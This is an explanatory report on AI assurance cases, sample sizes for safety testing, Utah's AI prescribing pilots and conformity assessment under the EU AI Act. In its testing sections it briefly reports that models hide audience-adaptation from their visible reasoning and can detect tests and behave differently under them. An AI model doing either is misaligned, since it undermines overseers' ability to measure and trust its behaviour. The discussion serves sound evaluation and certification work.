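*For adult chest X-rays from the three named scanners, in hospitals where a radiologist reads every X-ray the same day, the tool gets collapsed lungs seen sooner without adding unacceptable risk.*

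Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A strong challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the training and test X-rays resemble those the hospitals will take | Counts by scanner, position, age and sex; specialists' checks of the labels | Many of the collapsed lungs already have a chest drain, so the tool may have learned to spot the drain |
| **Model:** it stays within the limits for missed collapses and false alarms | Results on the hidden X-rays, including rotated copies | Radiologists labelled these X-rays by eye, so a collapse too faint for them counts as a healthy lung |
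| **People:** radiologists reach flagged X-rays within 30 minutes and still find collapses the tool misses | The six-month hospital trial | The radiologists knew about the trial, and may grow careless after a year of good results |

Safety engineers call such challenges defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true.

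A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the standing test already have a drain. The tool catches 594 of these and 356 of the other 400. It therefore catches 95% overall, which meets the limit, but only 89% of the untreated cases, where the alarm is needed. The company has to find more X-rays of untreated patients, retrain the model and test it on new hidden images.

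The doubt about the labels is harder to remove. The company could compare them with CT scans, which show some collapses that X-rays do not, but doctors order CT scans for only some patients. The company might narrow its claim to collapses that a specialist can see on an X-ray.

Nobody can tell before release whether radiologists will grow careless. The company records this as a remaining risk, names somebody to watch it, and arranges for a second radiologist to re-read a sample of unflagged X-rays each month. The certifier then has to decide whether these measures are enough, and should be more suspicious of a case that records no remaining doubts.

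### What machine learning changes

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and measure how much of the code their tests have run. When a test fails, they can usually find the faulty line.

Developers train the X-ray software on labelled examples, adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels, so no line of its code describes a collapsed lung. One X-ray may run nearly all the code, which means code coverage can approach 100% after a single test and still provide almost no evidence about the next patient. Some researchers count how many of a network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this is not strictly comparable to code coverage, although it helps to find unusual inputs. They see a similar limit in mathematical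 proofs, since proving that a model's answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 0.06 does little to show how the model will perform in rain.

Hawkins and colleagues also describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what anyone has written down. A radiologist can recognise an urgent X-ray without a definition, but a developer needs a label for every image. Developers often use the data in place of the missing specification, so any gap in the data becomes a gap in the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

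AMLAS deals with this by setting requirements for the data as well as the model. Developers must specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data should be, check the data against those requirements, and justify any shortfall. They can rarely collect complete data. In one of the York examples, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. A developer who doesn't have data for every combination has to explain why the missing ones don't matter.

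AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each, the developer fills in a template argument, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage. An outsider can therefore trace a requirement through the data and tests, though not necessarily through the code. The paperwork is considerable, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for software that brakes for pedestrians, reports that the process results in 34 items of safety evidence. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that someone has already decided how safe the whole system must be.

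#### General-purpose models

AMLAS starts from a defined use, which a general chatbot does not have. York's later paper, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole system around a model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. For general-purpose models, the paper adapts building-block arguments from *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024).

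Clymer and colleagues listed 16 arguments a developer might use, and rated each on how soon anyone could make it, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would extend to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. The highest-ranked arguments were based on monitoring, on reasoning that the model writes out for people to read, and on testbeds, where developers try safety methods on stand-in systems. Written-out reasoning looks less dependable now, since Transluce found that newer models adapt to their audience without this showing in their visible reasoning.

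Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier models start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as simulating bird strikes on engines, but their safety argument rests mainly on the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want model developers to account for earlier choices too, such as changes to training that limit a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. They also criticise a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

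The criticism seems right, but a model developer will find it harder to act on than an engine maker would. Nobody can yet trace most of a large model's behaviour to particular design decisions, so its assurance case will have to rely more on tests.

### MITRE's assurance plan

An assurance case explains why a system is acceptable. An assurance plan sets out who will do what to make it acceptable and keep it that way. MITRE proposed a plan with 13 components in three groups:

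- **Managing the work (four components):** the steps for this particular system, the resources and timetable, the people who carry out and approve each step, and the organisation's own AI policies.
- **Describing the system (three):** its purpose and expected use, its testable requirements, and an assessment of its risks.
- **Keeping it assured (six):** procedures for records, software versions, changes, reported problems, monitoring and testing.

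A team fills in the plan as it discovers what could go wrong, ranks the risks, evaluates them and decides how to manage them. It draws on the experts and early tests, as well as the system's intended use, foreseeable misuse and known problems with similar systems. It then reassesses and records the remaining risk. MITRE accepts that some people may still find it too high.

MITRE tried this on a prototype robot that finds hospital patients, measures their vital signs with a camera and enters the results in their records. The team worried most that the robot would record one patient's readings under another's name, or get lost and delay treatment. It redesigned the software so that the robot would mix up patients only if several unlikely failures coincided, and added a separate positioning system, similar to indoor GPS. These changes introduced new ways to fail, so the team repeated the process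 and ended with 58 risks. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with people, the team judged the risks adequately controlled.

The pilot is good evidence that the process can improve a design, but weaker evidence about certification, because MITRE assessed its own robot and only sketched the six procedures for keeping it assured. In another MITRE pilot, some problems came from how the designers had captured specialist knowledge, and MITRE did not expect any standard metric to reveal them.

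Kapusta and colleagues, one of whom worked on MITRE's process, combine the plan with an assurance case. They worry that separate reviewers can each approve a dangerous system. Security testers may look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and both may miss that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by showing it a doctored image. If both groups have to support the same top claim, someone has a reason to ask about risks that neither review covers.

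### A prototype for outside assessors

An outside assessor also needs a way to question a company that has no assurance case, or a poor one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University, offers the prototype mentioned earlier, which includes a template for the assessor's report as well as the interview questions, chart of responsibilities and rating scale.

The assessor identifies the people in each role, from leaders and developers to users and those the system affects. After interviewing them and collecting data, code and documents, the assessor grades the process and the results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then gets one of four verdicts:

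1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The verdict of inadequate access is a good idea, since an assessor who lacks documents can report that instead of guessing.

The Carnegie Mellon team tried the prototype on two real systems. It interviewed four employees about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and seven people about a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The document tool had failed before the researchers arrived. Leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, and they had not properly consulted the people who would use it. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user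 of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what both teams knew about their own systems, which is a reason to begin assessing early.

Six experts also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the prototype was sound, but one thought it was too general and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any of their past employers agreeing to outside assessment. Some people without technical backgrounds struggled with the questions.

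These tests show that interviews can uncover bad decisions, but not that the grades are right. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not test the half of the method that judges results. They also worry that companies might use such an assessment for show. The prototype gives its grading categories equal weight whatever the use, whereas one unanswered hazard can defeat a safety case. A certifier of the X-ray tool could use the interview questions but would still need the argument that a safety case provides.

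### The case against assurance cases

The company seeking certification usually writes the assurance case, and it knows the conclusion before it starts. Its staff may accept weak evidence that the tool is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto in favour of assurance cases, concedes that this confirmation bias is a natural concern when people build a case to support a system.

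The work can also become a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had missed the danger, and had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades.

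Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The timing matters. If the X-ray company starts its case before it gathers data, a warning about chest drains can change which X-rays it looks for. If it waits until after training, its staff will have a strong incentive to argue that the drains make no difference.

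#### Explicit counter-arguments

*Assurance 2.0* recommends searching systematically for defeaters and recording each one and its answer in the case. It also describes a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Clymer and colleagues suggested something similar for frontier models, which they called a risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a good reason not to rely on a risk case alone, but a weaker reason not to use one alongside a safety case, because someone whose only job was to show that the X-ray tool fails would have had a fair chance of noticing the drains.

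*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. A company can answer many easy objections and leave out the hard one. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers find them difficult to check. It proposes a standard record for each defeater and demonstrates it in two case studies. This should make weak answers easier to spot, but it cannot supply objections that nobody has thought of.

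#### Independent challenge

Outsiders are more likely to think of objections that insiders have missed. *Assurance 2.0* regards competent outside reviewers as a good defence but notes that they mostly arrive towards the end, when changes are expensive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports two workshops on defeaters with people from the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory, and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The X-ray company could hold a workshop before it trains the model, with radiologists from hospitals that are not its customers. If the company pays and picks all the radiologists, they have the same conflict of interest as a certifier that depends on its client, so the certifier should choose some of them.

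#### Agreed rejection criteria

A company and its certifier can also agree, before any testing, on what would lead to a refusal. AMLAS calls for explicit criteria for acceptable risk at the start, and Kapusta and colleagues include completion criteria and approval gates in their framework. For the X-ray tool, the certifier might refuse a certificate if:

- the tool catches fewer than 90% of bedside collapses on any of the three scanners;
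- the developers saw the hidden X-rays before the final test;
- a serious challenge has neither an answer nor a named person responsible for the remaining risk.

Without such an agreement, a company that scores 88% will probably find a reason why 88% is acceptable, and a certifier that wants to keep its client may go along with it.

The agreement also needs to cover repeat attempts. Suppose the tool falls slightly short of the limit and has a one-in-five chance of passing any test by luck. If the company makes trivial changes and tries five times, each time on fresh X-rays, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least once. The certifier should therefore see the results of every attempt and either limit the number of attempts or make each retest harder to pass.

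## Working out how much testing a safety claim needs

After a certifier and a company agree on a limit, they still have to decide how large the test should be, because a poor tool can pass a small test by luck. A short calculation shows that some safety claims are easy to test, while others would need far more testing than is feasible.

### A test with no failures

Suppose the X-ray tool from earlier sections misses a share *p* of urgent cases. Its chance of catching all of *n* independent urgent cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that misses 1% has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 cases, so a perfect score on 100 is poor evidence that the tool misses fewer than 1%. On 299 cases, its chance of a perfect score falls to just under 5%.

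To get a general rule, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure. For more than about 30 tests, it is close to 3/*n*.

The 95% means that a tool as bad as the limit, or worse, would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run, not that the tool is 95% likely to be safe. If 100 companies each submitted a tool that missed exactly 1% of urgent cases, about five would pass.

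Only urgent cases count towards this claim, since the tool cannot miss a collapsed lung in a healthy patient. If 2% of patients are urgent, the test needs 50 patients for each urgent case.

| Claimed miss rate | Urgent cases needed, with no miss | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

A company can avoid most of this work by taking known collapses from hospital archives. But archives contain only the collapses somebody noticed, so the hardest cases may be missing. The company would also need a separate sample to measure false alarms.

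Each patient group for which the company makes a separate claim needs its own 299 urgent cases. Three scanners and two positions (standing and bedside) make six groups, which need 1,794 cases. If the company tests 299 cases in total and only 20 are bedside X-rays, a perfect score supports only the claim that the bedside miss rate is below about 14%.

#### What one miss costs

If the tool misses one of the 299, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To support the original claim despite one miss, the company would have needed 473 cases.

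| Misses | Urgent cases needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 1,693 |

The company and its certifier have to pick a row before the test starts. Otherwise, the company could add cases whenever it sees a miss, which would give it repeated attempts to pass.

The larger tests are less likely to fail good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5% of urgent cases meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of catching every case in a test of 299. With 1,693 cases and ten misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 75%, and the public gets the same protection.

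The same reasoning applies to the earlier requirement that the tool catch at least 95% of collapses. Catching 950 out of 1,000 does not support that claim with 95% confidence, because a slightly worse tool could easily have done as well. The tool would have to catch at least 962.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the start-up Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to adults without a doctor's visit. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes.

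The AI may choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes "hard stops", rules that block a patient or send the case to a human. They apply to minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with severe acne or conditions that make the drugs unsafe.

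Physicians check less of the AI's work as the pilot goes on.

| Stage | Patients | Check by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human | None given |

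ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly sampling in the last stage, but the state's own account lists monthly sampling. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and the state's written approval. It must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

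Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and patients keep their right to sue. In its agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expressly does not endorse the technology, so Nolla has permission to run a trial but no certificate. Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the state supervises its prescribing pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs federal review, which a state cannot waive.

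#### What 100 and 500 patients can show

No disagreements in 100 prescriptions would support an error rate below about 3%, and none in 500 would support one below about 0.6%. But Nolla can advance with five disagreements in 100, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10%. A system whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time has an 18% chance of passing the first gate.

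A physician's disagreement with the AI may be harmless, since two good dermatologists can prefer different creams. Physicians' agreement can also be misleading, because they see the AI's recommendation before they judge it and may approve a choice they would not have made themselves.

The rule about hard stops is less strict than it sounds. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, and the system stops all ten. That result would support only a claim that the system misses fewer than about 26% of such patients. The state could learn much more by having testers pose as several hundred ineligible patients. Its outside auditors are supposed to stress-test these rules, which may serve the same purpose.

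Sampling could begin in late December 2026 at the earliest. Suppose Nolla then issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100. The sample has about a 65% chance of including an error if ten of the 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, but only a 10% chance if one is. Finding no errors in five monthly samples would support an error rate below 0.6%, provided that the system stayed the same. Monthly sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect a general decline in the AI's performance, but it would often miss rare errors, so the state depends on patients reporting side effects to find them.

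Utah has corrected a sample-size mistake in a pilot where Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so a group of drugs with hardly any prescriptions could have qualified based on results from other groups. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group.

These numbers seem adequate for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage, but they would be far too small for a drug that can stop a patient's heart.

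### Why test-driving takes so long

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. They would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

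One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and ten would raise it to nearly 1.6 billion. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even more miles. RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The 2020 paper also argues that RAND and two car-industry groups used a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

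The required mileage also depends on what is counted. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the 275 million miles to about 300 million, which barely changes the conclusion. The choice of harm matters much more, because crashes that injure somebody are so much more common that about 5.4 million miles without one would be enough.

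A bigger fleet would also shorten the testing. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but the public would share the road with 10,000 cars whose safety was unproven.

### One failure in a billion hours

For some aircraft computers, engineers want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously.

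Two papers from 1993 argued that cleverer testing can't avoid the problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined the usual suggestions one by one. Its target was even harder, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.

Testing can take impractically long even if developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But remaining bugs take longer to find as the program improves, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

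Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs about 16 days of testing, but a flight computer that receives ten a second needs over a million years. Someone also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

Several teams could each write a version of the program, with the output chosen by majority vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in ten billion. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult case. Showing independence by experiment would take as much testing as the developers had hoped to avoid.

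Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reliability researchers in London, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. Suppose someone initially considers every possible failure rate equally plausible, then sees a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *s* hours is then *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system with 1,000 failure-free hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For that chance to reach 95%, it would need 19,000 failure-free hours first. Testing therefore gives strong confidence only about periods much shorter than the test, unless there was already good reason to trust the system.

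Neither paper rules out measuring software reliability at ordinary levels. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the levels that have scientific support as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A 1% miss rate for an X-ray tool is well within the measurable range, but a claim that a general-purpose model will not cause a catastrophe once in a billion conversations is outside it.

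### How the assumptions fail

All these sample sizes are minimums, because the formula relies on conditions that real tests seldom meet.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 299 urgent X-rays come from 100 patients, about three each, a tool that handles a patient's first image correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. In the worst case, the company has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 1% to 3%.

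The test cases must also resemble those the system will meet in use, because miles driven on dry motorways reveal little about driving in snow. In a 2016 discussion of the RAND figures, an engineer calculated that a million miles would be enough to compare ordinary crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers.

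Incorrect grading is harder to notice. If the specialists who grade the X-ray tool overlook half of its misses, 299 X-rays with no recorded misses support only the claim that the true miss rate is below 2%. Testing more X-rays with the same graders would lower that limit, but it would always be twice the limit the company reports.

If the company changes the model after the test, the old results are for a product it no longer sells. Even a repair, such as retraining the tool on the one collapse it missed, may make it worse at something else, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

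Finally, the formula assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. Suppose one odd phrase makes a prescribing chatbot fail, and ordinary patients would use it once in a million conversations. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but a person who discovers the phrase can use it every time and tell others. The formula also fails for models that detect when they are being tested, because their behaviour in tests is not a sample of their behaviour in use.

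### What can make up the difference

Simulation lets a developer cheaply test a car over millions of miles overnight and stage a child running into the road as often as it likes. This is an excellent way to find failures, but a clean run shows only that the car is safe in the simulator. To match human drivers, a car must cause no more than about one death per 92 million miles. If the simulator leaves out a deadly situation that real cars meet every 10 million miles, even a trillion simulated miles cannot show that the car meets that standard. Developers need road data to check the simulator, and they have the least data on the rarest events.

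Prior evidence can reduce how much testing a safety claim needs. A participant in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues, reasoning that nobody builds a car without precautions. Safe driving then adds to the confidence people already had, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

As a simplified example, suppose the X-ray tool is either flawless or misses 1% of urgent cases, and it passes the test of 299 cases. A certifier who was 90% sure beforehand that the tool was flawless would now put the chance of a flaw at about 0.5%, while one who was only 50% sure would put it at about 5%. Because the result depends so much on the starting figure, the company has to justify that figure in its assurance case.

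Nolla also relies on prior evidence. Its medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none of those cases had produced an error, they would support an error rate below 0.03%. Nolla has reported a weaker result, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The state should ask what happened in the cases where clinicians did not agree.

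Design limits are often the best option because they reduce what the tests have to show. Nolla's AI cannot prescribe pills, so its worst possible mistake is much less serious than it might have been. Engineers can check a simple rule that blocks pregnant patients by reading the code and trying every possible answer, although the rule still depends on patients telling the truth. With the X-ray tool, a radiologist reads every image the same day, so a collapse the tool misses is diagnosed later that day. The delay can still be dangerous, but the tool's error rate doesn't have to be as low as it would if the tool worked alone.

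**Staged release** collects evidence from real use while few people are exposed. After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so the next *m* people could suffer up to about 3*m*/*n* errors on average. In Utah, even after 100 clean cases, there could be about 15 wrong prescriptions among the next 500 patients. That is probably tolerable for acne creams, and a physician will look at each case within about a week. If each error could kill someone, 15 would be far too many, and the next stage would have to be much smaller. Staged release does not help at all where even one failure would be a disaster, because it reveals the problem only after a failure has happened.

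## Getting a high-risk system assessed under the EU AI Act

A company with a sound assurance case and a large enough test must still complete a legal procedure, which the AI Act calls conformity assessment, before it can sell a high-risk system in the European Union. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the company carries out this assessment alone.

### The provider's steps

Suppose a company sells employers software that ranks job applicants. The Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked, takes the company through eight steps:

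1. Classify the system. Hiring is in Annex III, and the software profiles people, so the company cannot claim the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.
2. Meet the requirements for the system itself, which cover risk management, data, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. Compile technical documentation. It describes what the system is for, how the developers built and trained it, how it performed in tests, and how the company will monitor it after sale.
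4. Run a quality management system, with written procedures for jobs such as testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents.
5. Choose the assessment route and complete the assessment.
6. Sign an EU declaration of conformity, in which the company takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
7. Affix the CE mark, which can be digital for software.
8. Register the company and the system in an EU database before selling it.

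The route in step 5 is internal control. The company checks that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows the AI system does too, and that the way it developed the system and plans to monitor it matches the documentation. It doesn't have to send the result to anyone, but an authority can ask for the documents later. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, explains the procedure.

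On software like this, a CE mark with no identification number after it means the provider did its own assessment. If a notified body had taken part, its number would follow the mark. An employer who sees the mark may still assume that an outsider has examined the software.

### Choosing the route

Under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*, as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system can find its route by answering these questions in order:

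1. Does one of the product-safety laws on the Act's list cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added, even if Annex III also lists the use.
2. If not, is the system biometric? If it isn't, the provider uses internal control. This applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement.
3. If it is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements for the system? If so, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
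4. Will a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, use the biometric system? If so, the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices AI already on the market, does the notified body's job. Other providers may pick any notified body in the EU.

Biometric systems therefore need an outside assessor mainly when there is no standard to follow. This makes some sense, because without a standard somebody has to decide how accurate face recognition should be, and a provider would be tempted to decide in its own favour. But a new standard doesn't make the system less dangerous, and it may still leave the important decision to the provider, as the draft standard on risk management does.

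Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) identifies such rules for some toys, machines and boats. A boat maker that uses AI as a safety component can keep this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Most of those standards are unfinished, so for now the option is mostly unavailable in practice.

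It was unclear whether such a boat counted as high-risk, because the Act's product route covers only products that require third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argued that it did, because otherwise the rule about AI standards would never apply. The European Union kept that rule in its July 2026 regulation and added that a high-risk classification does not remove the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which is consistent with their interpretation.

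They also found a gap in the AI Act. Medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even in its higher risk classes, so none of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to AI in those devices, including the ones a provider could check for itself.

### What a notified body examines

Suppose another company sells software to shops for inferring customers' moods from camera images. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so the company may need a notified body to audit its quality management system and examine the product's technical documentation. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for this work because the assessment covers more than the management system.

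Annex VII of the Act sets out how far the notified body can look:

| Evidence | Access |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality-system records | Always |
| Training, validation and test data | Full access where relevant, as far as the job requires, remotely if appropriate |
| Further tests | It may demand them, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| The trained model, including its parameters | Only after a reasoned request, once other reasonable checks have proved insufficient |

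This is much better access than many private AI auditors get. The limit on inspecting the model seems tolerable, since a certifier usually learns more from testing a model than from reading the millions of numbers inside it. But the certifier needs its own data for those tests. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that its members may need independent, well-documented datasets. The EU's planned system for sharing health data will not be fully running in time to supply them.

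Suppose the notified body finds that the mood software's training images include hardly any people over 70. If the data don't meet the Act's requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain how they fall short. The company must then retrain the model before applying again.

The Act also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier. An applicant must declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. But an applicant can still choose a lenient body for its first application.

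A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in a regulated product, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. The body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may test the AI system again. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the AI system no longer complies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

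### A biometric provider with nobody to assess it

Suppose the mood software is ready for sale in December 2027, when the duties for Annex III uses begin, and the standards have not changed since late 2026. The only standard the Commission has cited, EN 18286, covers the company's quality management system. A biometric provider can use internal control only if it has applied standards or common specifications for aspects of the system itself, such as its data and accuracy. EN 18286 does not cover these, and there are no common specifications, so the company must find a notified body.

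That body must be designated for this kind of system. The July 2026 regulation added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. One series covers AI in regulated products, another biometric uses, and a third technologies. The mood software would probably need a body with the codes for emotion recognition (AIB 0203) and for machine learning on images and video (AIH 0204).

To become a notified body, a certifier normally obtains accreditation and then applies to a national notifying authority. The authority checks the application and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only bodies that have completed this process may perform assessments under the Act. Many countries were not ready to run this process. As of June 17, 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had named both a notifying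 authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had named neither.

Two certifiers passed the first stage, accreditation, in March 2026. DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it for three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation for the same three kinds. Neither company announced that a member state had designated it, which must also happen before it can issue valid certificates. A customer could easily think both were ready to issue them, because DEKRA called itself "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" and BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* advertises accredited CE certification.

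It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated by late 2026, and there may well have been none for biometric systems. *Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies, with their identification numbers and the activities each may perform. The company should check that list before paying for an assessment.

If the list has no suitable body, the company cannot legally sell its new product. Article 43 makes no exception for a provider that can't find an assessor. National authorities can authorise a system temporarily for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, but a system that detects shoppers' moods is unlikely to qualify. The company would have to wait until a suitable body is designated, or until there are standards that let it assess itself.

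A competitor that lawfully sold even one unit of the same type and model before December 2, 2027 can keep selling that model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Some grace period is fair, since customers already depend on existing products, but this one rewards a company that rushes out an early version over one that spends another two months on testing. It also gives the early seller a reason not to improve its product afterwards.

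When a provider sells the same mood-detection software to the police, the law makes the market surveillance authority the assessor in place of a notified body. The police might therefore be able to buy the software at a time when a shop could not, provided that the authority has staff who can assess it.

### What the 2026 regulation changed

The European Union passed Regulation 2026/1744 partly because standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. The regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and for products by a year. It also set several dates for assessors and providers.

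| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
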